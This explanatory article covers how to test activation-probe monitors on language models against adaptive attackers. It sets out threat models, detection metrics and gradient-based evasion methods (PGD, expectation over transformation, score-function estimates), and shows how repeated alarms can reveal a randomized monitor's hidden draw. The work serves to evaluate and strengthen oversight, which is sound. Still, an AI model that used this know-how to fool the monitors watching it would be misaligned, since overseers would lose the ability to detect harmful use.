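# Testing Randomized and Multi-Layer Activation Monitors Against Adaptive Attacks

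## Activation monitors and the informed attacker

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. AI companies attach such monitors to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Some designs add deliberate randomness, and some read many parts of the network at once, so that attackers do not face a single fixed detector. Testing is needed to find out whether either measure is effective against an attacker who knows how the monitor works, but the results are easy to misinterpret, because a test may produce no successful evasions either when the monitor is strong or when the attack is weak.

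### From activations to an alarm

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. For an image, the input numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed operation to them (a common one replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token.

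A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant. Take an invented layer with three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and a probe with weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −0.5:

score = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−2 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1

With a threshold of 0.8, this input raises an alarm. To find the probe's weights, developers run the network on examples labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and adjust the probe until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. Training the probe does not change the network.

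In text, a linear probe scores every token, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues faced this problem at Google DeepMind when they built monitors for requests to attack computer systems (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. Taking the peak of a running average cut the misses to under 2% but raised alarms on almost 14% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

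### Detection rates

Suppose a test of some monitor gives these invented counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. The evasion rate is the share of harmful outcomes that raise no alarm at a stated false-positive rate, here 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Only harmful outcomes count, so an attacker who rewrites a request until the alarm stops has not evaded the monitor if the model's answer is then useless.

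When harmful requests are rare, a false-positive rate of 1% means that most alarms are false. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, this monitor would catch 90 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Developers therefore aim for much lower rates by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) compared several thresholds for one probe so that providers could choose one that fit their tolerance for risk. Anthropic made the opposite trade-off for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 (it does not say whether these are probes), accepting more blocked harmless requests in return for fewer misses.

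An evasion rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) likewise recommends reporting how many successful attacks the monitor stops at a fixed false-alarm budget.

### How an attack follows the gradient

Strong attacks use the gradient, a tool from training that is easiest to explain with an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and outputs a label such as "cat". A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from a goal, which in training is the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number one could adjust, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the network's weights against the gradient while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker instead leaves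 the weights fixed and changes the picture's pixels along the gradient, raising the loss until the label is wrong.

Without a limit the attacker could paint a dog over the cat, so testers impose one, for example that no pixel may change by more than 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent, the standard iterative attack, then repeats one update:

new image = projection (current image + step size × sign of the gradient)

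The projection pulls any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. (The name fits an attacker who writes the goal as a loss to push down; the procedure is the same.)

Imagine a picture of three pixels, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, and a classifier that outputs "cat" whenever this score is above zero:

score = 2 × first − second + 0.5 × third − 0.8

The score starts at 0.10. To reduce it, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. One step of 0.02 gives pixel values of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.58, and a score of 0.03. Another full step would put each pixel 0.04 from where it started, so the projection pulls them back to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.57. The score is now −0.005, and the label has flipped.

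The gradient is the same everywhere in this toy example, but in a real network it changes from point to point, so the attack recomputes it at every step and often restarts from several random positions. The attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't lead to a successful attack even though one exists. A tester who overlooks this will overestimate the strength of the defense.

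A probe's score depends on the pixels, so it has a gradient too. An attacker facing an image classifier with a monitor can combine two goals, a wrong label and a low monitor score, in one loss and run the same procedure. Computing this gradient exactly requires the weights of both the network and the probe. Whether the attacker has them is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, may do and must achieve.

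### What developers gain from probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model read every conversation can double a developer's bill, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe over all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model needs around 8 billion.

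Probes can be surprisingly accurate for their low cost. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini models prompted to do the same job, using an error measure that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe's error was 2.64%, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) but better than the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the two larger models. A combination that passed Flash only the prompts the probe was uncertain about had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide enough that this ordering is tentative.

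At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system on its developer's behalf. When its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the result for a separate classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than that classifier did. In the production system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange.

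Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. This is a good result for the system but weaker evidence about the probe, because the red-teamers also faced the second classifier and Claude's training to refuse, and because they worked by sending prompts and reading the replies. The program did not test what someone with the probe's weights and gradients could do.

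*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a newer reason for interest in these monitors. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring only the text therefore reveals less, and Lindsey concludes that tools for inspecting activations have become more urgent.

None of this provides robustness against a determined opponent. Kramár and colleagues write that "we are a long way from adversarial robustness in this domain", and that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that defeated activation monitors.

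### Random draws and many layers

Both probes above are fixed once training ends, so an attacker who has a copy can prepare against the exact detector that will run. With a randomized monitor, the attacker can't know in advance exactly which detector that will be. For example, an image classifier might have ten layers with a probe on each. For every image, the monitor picks three probes at random and averages their scores, which gives 120 possible combinations. Each random choice is called a draw. Other designs could add random noise to the activations or derive the settings from a secret key.

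Randomization should make an attack less effective because the attacker computes a gradient against one draw, but the monitor will score the image using another. It helps more when the draws differ more. If all ten probes respond to much the same features, a change that lowers one score will lower the other nine, and shuffling them will help little. An attacker who knows the design can also target the average over many draws, an approach known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

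The many-layer design gives the attacker more conditions to meet, since an input that looks harmless in one layer may still look harmful in another. It does not depend on keeping anything secret. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long list and fit a single linear probe to it, so the monitor still has one score and one threshold. One design in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies how to detect sabotage and deception by AI models, uses a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. Separate scores need a decision rule to combine them, such as raising an alarm when any probe does, when a majority do, or when the average score is high enough. The corresponding attack, called a joint attack, optimizes against every monitored layer and the decision rule at once.

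Extra layers helped in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, where the all-layer probe let the fewest attacks succeed and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. But those tests used recorded attacks, so they measure how well the probe recognizes existing attacks rather than how hard it is to build new ones. Layers are also not independent, because each computes its activations from those of earlier layers. Youstra and colleagues found that probes on most of the middle layers of their model worked about equally well. An attacker therefore has to hide the signal in many layers, but a change that hides it in one may well hide it in the others.

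### Why old attacks cannot settle the question

The easiest way to test a monitor is to run it on a collection of known attacks. A monitor that fails is weak, and the tester can stop there. Passing is much less conclusive, because robustness depends on the worst input that an attacker could construct within the limits, while the test score is an average over inputs that other people constructed, usually before the monitor existed.

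If a tester ignored the gradient and moved each pixel in the three-pixel picture up or down at random by the full 0.03, only one of the eight possible patterns would flip the label. With thousands of pixels, the share of patterns that work can be so small that a test on random patterns would find none, while an attack along the gradient might need only a few steps.

The Gemini results are similar. The selected probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 2.4% of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) made with publicly known techniques, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new disguises for known attack prompts and checked that the answers were still harmful. The probe missed 42.5% of these, and Flash missed 20.7%. The two collections differ in size and kind as well as age, so the higher miss rates can't be attributed to novelty alone. Still,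 testing only on the older collection would have ranked the two detectors in the wrong order for the new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each disguise in a single attempt, which is a much weaker attack than one that follows the probe's gradient.

A monitor can also pass an evaluation for the wrong reason. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* describes injection probes that could pass the standard evaluation by tracking how far the conversation had progressed and how much text the agent had just read, both of which are unrelated to whether an attack is present. Developers who repeatedly tune a monitor against one dataset run a related risk. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic benchmarks alone can lead to overfitting on limited test cases.

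Even with fresh attacks, how much a test reveals depends on the attackers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a predecessor of the production system, built from two language-model classifiers and no probe, in a paid program that drew 569,000 queries. No participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the program found one with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

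## Stating the claim and the attacker's powers

A test of a monitor begins with a written claim about which attackers the monitor should catch and how often. Testers should write the claim before running any attack, because afterwards they may be tempted to fit it to the result, for instance by deciding that the one attack that worked needed unrealistic access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes stating the claim the first of five steps for AI companies, and advises them to include the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions.

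"Our monitor is robust to adaptive attacks" is too vague to test. Whenever an attack succeeds, the developer can reply that the attacker knew too much or changed the input too far. Take again the image classifier with ten probes, where the monitor picks three at random for each picture and averages their scores. A testable claim about it would be:

> When the monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless pictures, the attacker gets a wrong label without an alarm on fewer than 10% of pictures. The attacker has all the weights and knows how the monitor picks its probes, but cannot predict which ones it will pick, and changes no pixel by more than 0.03.

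A single attack that does better than 10% refutes this claim. An attack that does worse supports it only weakly, since a better one may exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute (an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture). It also says that an attack must stay within the claim's limits to refute it. Someone who succeeds by changing pixels by 0.1 has learned something useful about the monitor but has not refuted this claim.

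### What the attacker knows

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent. That is too coarse for a randomized monitor, because an attacker may know the distribution of its random values without knowing the values themselves. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) suggest stating separately whether the attacker knows the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and the random values or only their distribution, and whether the attacker can send queries. They would assume that every attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

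Assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A system should remain secure even if the opponent knows everything about how it works except the key. Employees know the design, companies publish descriptions of it, and replacing it after a leak could take months, whereas a key is small and its owner can change it quickly. Carlini and colleagues therefore require that anything a defender wants to keep secret be easy to replace and that an attacker not be able to extract it by sending queries.

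The weights of an ordinary probe are a poor secret by this standard. Replacing them means training another probe, and an attacker with similar training data can do the same. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks prepared against an independently trained probe mostly worked on the original. A claim that assumes the attacker lacks the weights should therefore state whether the attacker has the training data or similar data. It is safer to assume the attacker has both the weights and the data.

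The attacker should know the distribution of the random draw, because it is part of the algorithm. Here, all 120 sets of three probes are equally likely. The draw itself can stay secret if it meets the two conditions, and whether it does depends largely on how long the monitor uses the same draw.

### How long a draw lasts

A monitor that makes a new draw for every request reveals the least. An attacker who sends the same picture 200 times and sees 60 alarms learns that it raises an alarm about 30% of the time. This is useful for comparing pictures but does not predict which probes will score the next one. (Resending a picture does give it another chance at a lucky draw.)

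If the monitor makes one random draw per account, the attacker can study that draw for as long as the account lasts, and a picture that gets past the monitor once will get past it every time. What the attacker learns doesn't carry over directly to other accounts, which have their own draws. But an attacker can open several accounts and keep the one with the weakest draw, so the claim should include the number of accounts one attacker may hold.

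If the operator draws the probes once per deployment, every user faces the same three until the operator changes them. Attackers can pool what they learn, and a picture that works for one attacker will work for the others. This example also has only 120 possible sets of probes, and an attacker who has the weights can calculate which of them would flag any given picture. Seeing whether a picture raises an alarm can at best halve the number of sets that remain possible, so seven well-chosen pictures could be enough to identify the draw, since 2⁷ is 128.

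Larger secrets can fail the same way if the attacker can recover them piece by piece. AI-Guardian, an image defense from 2023, covered some pixels of every image with a secret pattern and secretly shuffled the labels, using the same secrets throughout a deployment. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found the covered pixels by changing one pixel at a time and checking whether the output changed, which takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28 image. He recovered the shuffle from the public part of the model without querying the defended version, then fitted the pattern using outputs he already had. Each of the three steps worked perfectly on 100 test models. Under the defense's own threat model, the attack cut its robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

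Some defenses exclude such attacks by assumption. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a public algorithm with a secret key, following Kerckhoffs's principle, but assumes that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key. This assumption fails for a public service, where any user can see those outputs. Replacing the key is also slow because it requires retraining the model.

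### What the attacker can see and change

A monitor that blocks requests reveals its alarms to the attacker, whereas one that only logs them for staff does not. The claim should specify which kind of monitor it covers. Aremu and colleagues give their attacker unlimited computing power and unlimited use of the language model, but the attacker cannot see the alarms. The researchers say their results do not extend to attackers who can query the monitor. A monitor that only logs alarms can still leak information about them, though more slowly, if the operator suspends accounts after several alarms. Scores reveal more than alarms because a score shows whether a small change helped, even when the alarm still goes off.

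The claim must also state how much the attacker may change the input. A pixel limit such as 0.03 is a convenient stand-in for "still looks like the same picture". Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a defense that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A monitor that passes has been shown to work only against small pixel changes. For some inputs, measuring distance from the original makes little sense, and the claim can instead require that the attack still serve its purpose. For example, a disguised malicious program must still do its damage.

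### What counts as success

An attack succeeds when it causes a harmful outcome without raising an alarm. For the image classifier, the harmful outcome is a wrong label. If avoiding an alarm were enough, an unaltered cat picture would count as a successful attack 99% of the time, even though nothing harmful happened.

Counting only wrong labels, by contrast, can make an attack look more successful than it is. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) tried a simple one-step attack on an image classifier guarded by an activation monitor. The monitor came from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), which plants weaknesses in a classifier so that attacks move towards them and produce recognizable activations. The classifier's accuracy fell to 6%, but in 99.4% of pairs of one attacked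 and one harmless picture, the monitor gave the attacked picture the higher score, so it could have caught almost all of the attacked pictures.

The joint count does not show why attempts failed. Bryniarski and colleagues report the share of attempts that change the label without raising an alarm, at a fixed false-positive rate such as 5%. They point out that a result of 94% could mean that every attempt changed the label and 6% raised alarms, or that 94% changed the label and none raised an alarm. The evasion rate leaves out attempts that never became harmful. If 200 attempts yield two wrong labels and the monitor misses one, the evasion rate is 50%, but only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Testers should therefore report the numbers of attempts, harmful outcomes, and harmful outcomes without an alarm.

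Testing a language model also requires judging which answers are harmful. Aremu and colleagues used other AI models as judges and note that those models' blind spots may affect their figures. The claim should state which judge was used, since one that passes harmful answers as harmless will make the attacker look weaker.

### Fixing the threshold first

The tester must set the threshold before the attack starts. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they can run the monitor on 10,000 harmless inputs that were not used to train it and choose the score that only 100 of them exceed. Aremu and colleagues do this once for each secret key and use the same threshold for every attack.

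Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the attacks score around 0.75. A tester who then lowers the threshold to 0.70 can report that the monitor caught every attack. But the lower threshold might flag 4% of harmless inputs, and an attacker who knew about it would have aimed for 0.65. Athalye and colleagues point out that an adaptive attack has to account for any change to the defense. Moving the threshold is such a change, so the tester has to run the attack again.

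Random draws complicate calibration. A threshold shared across all draws could flag 1% of harmless pictures on average, but 0.2% under some draws and 3% under others. The average is adequate if the monitor makes a new draw for every request. If it makes one draw per deployment, users face the false-positive rate of that draw, so the tester needs to calibrate the threshold separately for each draw.

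The harmless data must also resemble the inputs the monitor will receive in use. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their thresholds on data that differed from their test data and contained no long prompts, which helps explain why one of their probes raised many false alarms on long prompts. Testers should check the promised false-alarm rate on fresh harmless data and judge the claim at the rate they measure.

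### Limits on computing and queries

Athalye and colleagues say it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker's computation, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. They consider two defenses equally robust if an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they cite an attack that needed a million.

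Past attacks suggest that it is unsafe to assume limits on an attacker's computing power or skill. In 2018, Xie and colleagues defended an image classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture, and dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the average over those choices and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. As for skill, GPT-4 wrote all the code for Carlini's 2023 attack on AI-Guardian, following his instructions.

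This argument covers work that attackers do on their own machines. Someone without the weights may have to learn from a service's replies, and the operator can count those, slow them down or close the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose measuring the attacker's cost as:

cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

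One study of image attacks that use only the final label found that at least half of the queries were of the kind a security filter would flag. One attack typically needed 4,555 queries, of which 3,843 would be flagged. The study's redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but sometimes needed hundreds of times more unflagged ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a query and the added cost of a flag. Suppose one attack makes 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, and another makes 200,000 queries, 300 of them flagged. The second is cheaper only if each flag adds more than 995 times the cost of a query. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that earlier stealthy attacks made millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged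 ones, and that the unflagged queries also cost money.

So a service can impose real limits on attackers, but they are easy to overestimate. Attackers can buy more accounts, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, or do most of the search on a copy of the monitor and send the service only the finished input. False alarms also restrict how harshly an operator can respond. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if alarms are independent. An operator that closed accounts after a single alarm would soon lose most of its honest users.

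The two positions are compatible if the claim treats computation and queries separately. It should assume no limit on attackers' own computation. It may cap queries or flags if the service enforces the cap across accounts. The tester should then report both counts, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, along with the result when the cap is lifted. Every test also has its own attack budget, because testers run out of time. That budget describes how hard the testers tried, and attackers may continue past it.

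### One monitor, four attackers

Suppose testers attack the ten-probe monitor with 200 pictures that the classifier normally labels correctly. They have fixed the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1% and allow no pixel to change by more than 0.03. The monitor makes a new draw for each finished picture. The testers repeat the test with four attackers, each of whom knows everything the previous one knew and more. The counts are invented.

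| What the attacker has | Wrong label | Wrong label, no alarm | Evasion rate | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's weights, but no idea that a monitor exists | 200 | 6 | 3% | 3% |
| Also the monitor's design and similar training data | 190 | 38 | 20% | 19% |
| Also the probes' weights and the odds of each draw | 180 | 90 | 50% | 45% |
| Also the draw that will score each picture | 180 | 162 | 90% | 81% |

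The first test supports only the claim that the monitor catches most attacks of this kind by attackers who don't know it exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) included such an attacker, and Carlini and colleagues report that its authors now regret not making clear that they did so only to expose very weak defenses. The test is still a quick way to reject a monitor, but passing it means little. For example, the monitor of Shan and colleagues caught at least 94% of standard attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but when Bryniarski and colleagues used full access to both the classifier and the monitor, essentially all of their attacks succeeded at the same false-positive rate.

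The second test supports a claim that holds only while the probes' weights stay secret. The developer would have to withdraw the claim if the weights leaked, and perhaps sooner if an attacker trained better substitute probes than the testers did.

The written claim is about the third attacker, which is also the attacker Athalye and colleagues assume for randomized defenses. According to the claim, this attacker would succeed on fewer than 10% of pictures. The attack succeeded on 45%, so the claim is false. If the testers had stopped after the first attacker, they would have reported a 3% success rate and believed the monitor had passed.

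The fourth test shows how the monitor performs once its randomness no longer protects it. The difference between 45% and 81% is an estimate of how much the unpredictable draw helped against these particular attacks. If the developer later saved effort by making only one draw per deployment, and the monitor visibly blocked pictures, the third attacker could work out the draw from a handful of alarms, and the developer should then publish the 81% figure.

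## Attacking the average over random draws

Each random draw gives a different gradient, so an attacker who knows the odds of each draw but not the draw itself can't tell which gradient to follow. The usual approach is to attack the average over draws. Several published defenses looked strong only because their developers did this badly or skipped it.

### Why one draw misleads

Take an invented monitor that picks one of two probes with equal odds for each picture. Both scores depend on two pixels:

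score A = 3 × first + second

score B = −3 × first + second

An attacker who computes the gradient from probe A alone will lower both pixels. If no pixel may change by more than 0.03, this lowers A's score by 0.12 but raises B's by 0.06, making an alarm from B more likely. The first pixel cancels out in the average of the two scores, so an attacker who uses the gradient of the average will lower only the second. This reduces both scores by 0.03, which is a much smaller gain against A but works whichever probe the monitor picks.

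Using a new draw at every step does not fully solve the problem, because the standard attack keeps only the sign of the gradient. For example, a pixel's gradient might be 0.1 in nine draws out of ten and −5 in the tenth. The average is −0.41, so raising the pixel lowers the average score. But an attacker who took the sign of each draw's gradient separately would lower the pixel nine times out of ten. The attacker therefore has to average the gradients across draws before taking the sign.

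### The gradient of an average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes the average loss the thing to optimize. Write L(x, t) for the loss on picture x under draw t, and p(t) for the probability of that draw. Then:

average loss = p(1) × L(x, 1) + p(2) × L(x, 2) + …

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the monitor makes its draw without regard to the picture, each p(t) is a constant, and it simply multiplies the gradient of its own term:

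gradient of average loss = p(1) × gradient of L(x, 1) + p(2) × gradient of L(x, 2) + …

The right-hand side is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can compute because each draw is a fixed detector. For the monitor that averages three of ten probes, the sum has 120 terms, one for each possible set of three. If the loss is the score itself, the attacker needs only ten gradients, because each probe appears in 36 of the 120 sets and so the average over draws equals the average of all ten probes.

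Random noise can take infinitely many values, so the sum becomes an integral. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the gradient and the average can then be swapped only if the loss is continuous in the input (has no jumps) for every draw.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that would fool an image classifier from any angle, not to attack randomized defenses. Their random draws were camera positions, lighting and printing errors. They optimized the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. Even when EOT works, randomness can therefore force an attacker to make a larger change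 than a single draw would require.

### When the odds depend on the input

Some designs choose their random settings by looking at the input, for instance by sampling the most active parts of the network more often. The probabilities then shift as the attacker changes the picture, and the product rule gives each draw a second term:

p(t) × gradient of L(x, t) + L(x, t) × gradient of p(t)

The added term accounts for how changing the input changes the probability of each draw. Leaving it out can make an attack fail. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the monitor uses probe A with probability x and probe B otherwise. Probe A always gives a score of 5 and probe B always gives 1. Neither score changes with x, so the gradient is zero for every draw, and the average of those gradients is also zero. But the average score is 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which has a gradient of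 4. The attacker should lower x so that the monitor picks B more often, but plain EOT averages only the zero gradients, so it doesn't show which way to change x.

The missing term can also be estimated from samples. The gradient of p(t) equals p(t) times the gradient of log p(t), so the term is the average over draws of the loss times the gradient of log p(t). Statisticians call this the score-function estimator (unrelated to a monitor's score). Several groups derived it independently in the 1960s, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that it is correct on average but can have high variance. In the small example at x = 0.5, each sample gives either 10 or −2, while the correct value is their average, 4.

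### How many draws to sample

An attacker who can't sum over every draw samples n of them at each step:

estimated gradient = (gradient for draw 1 + … + gradient for draw n) / n

Let σ be the standard deviation of a pixel's gradient from one draw to the next. The draws are independent, so the sum of n gradients has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of that, σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

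If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Averaging 16 draws reduces this to 16%, and averaging 100 draws reduces it to 0.6%.

The error in the averaged gradient, σ/√n, depends on how widely the gradients scatter and how many draws the attacker samples, not on how many draws are possible. A monitor with a billion settings is therefore no harder to average over than one with a thousand if the gradients scatter equally widely. Carlini and colleagues warn developers against assuming that an exponentially large set of random choices makes attacks exponentially harder. An attacker can often find an input that works across a moderate number of choices, and it will then work on most of the others.

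How many draws are enough depends on the defense. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) attacked four classifiers that add random noise inside the network. Using more than 16 draws per step improved their attacks little. Averaging over draws gives a more accurate gradient at the current picture, but a jagged loss can change so much within one step that following this gradient doesn't help the attack. The researchers therefore also averaged over copies of the picture with a little noise added to the pixels, which smooths the loss.

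Against one of the four defenses, a ten-step attack with neither kind of averaging left the classifier 50.6% accurate. Averaging over 16 draws lowered this to 49.1%, averaging over 16 noisy copies to 48.7%, and doing both to 34.8%. The combination computes 256 gradients per step, compared with 16 for either kind alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Neither kind alone matched the combination with up to 32 samples, but that is still far fewer than 256. A failed EOT attack with 16 draws per step is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

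### Scores and alarms

The attacker's actual goal is to reduce the probability of an alarm. An alarm is a step function of the score, off up to the threshold and on above it. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so averaging the gradient over random draws also gives zero.

This remains true even when the probability of an alarm changes smoothly. Suppose a monitor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its score, and a picture scores exactly at the threshold before the noise. The monitor raises an alarm half the time, and a small increase in the score raises that probability at a rate of about 0.4 per unit. But in almost every draw, a tiny change to the picture doesn't change the alarm, so the average of the gradients is zero even though the gradient of the average is about 0.4. The swap fails because the alarm jumps between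 off and on, which violates the continuity condition.

The score-function estimator avoids this problem because it never differentiates the alarm. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that it works for objectives that are not continuous. In the example, the attacker would multiply the alarm (0 or 1) by the noise added in each draw, average the products, and get 0.4. Because such estimates are noisy, attackers usually replace the alarm with something smooth, such as the monitor's score or the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. They lower the average of this substitute and expect the alarm rate to fall too, which it often does.

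### Two probes that break the average attack

This does not always follow. Suppose a monitor takes two numbers as input and picks one of two probes at random, with equal probability. One probe reads the first number, the other reads the second, and each raises an alarm if its number is above 1. The input starts at (2, 2), so an alarm is certain. The limit on changes to the input applies to the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

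The average score is half the sum of the two numbers, so its gradient is the same for both, and the attack lowers them equally. The attack could instead use the whole allowance to lower only one number.

| Distance allowed | Move | New input | Average score | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Both equally | (1.15, 1.15) | 1.15 | 100% |
| 1.2 | First only | (0.80, 2.00) | 1.40 | 50% |
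| √2, about 1.41 | Both equally | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0% |
| √2, about 1.41 | First only | (0.59, 2.00) | 1.29 | 50% |

At a distance of 1.2, equal movement gives the lowest possible average score and still sets off both probes. Moving one number gives a worse average and halves the detection rate. A tester who attacked only the average score would report that the monitor catches everything, when the correct figure is 50%. At √2, equal movement silences both probes and is the better attack. The average score misleads only between these two regimes, at distances from 1 up to √2, where the attacker can silence either probe but not both. (Below 1, no attack works.)

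The example simplifies one from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), in which Dbouk and Shanbhag studied image defenses that pick one of several classifiers at random. They proved that, even for linear classifiers, an attack on the average loss can fail to find a successful change when one exists. Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time. For each, it generates a change that would fool that classifier and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. The attack therefore checks each change against expected accuracy, which the attacker wants to lower, instead of the average loss, which is a smooth substitute for it.

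The difference was large on real networks. On a standard set of small photographs, one ensemble of two classifiers was 61.1% accurate under the average-loss attack, compared with 45.7% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Under the researchers' attack, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 40.7%, below the single classifier's. With only two classifiers, the average-loss attack's average can be computed exactly, so the gap can't be due to sampling error.

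Random restarts did not strengthen the average-loss attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran it with ten random restarts and kept the result with the highest average loss for each picture. The ensemble's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than the 62.80% after one random start. The restarts raised the average loss without causing more errors. Testers who use restarts should therefore choose among the results by the measured alarm rate.

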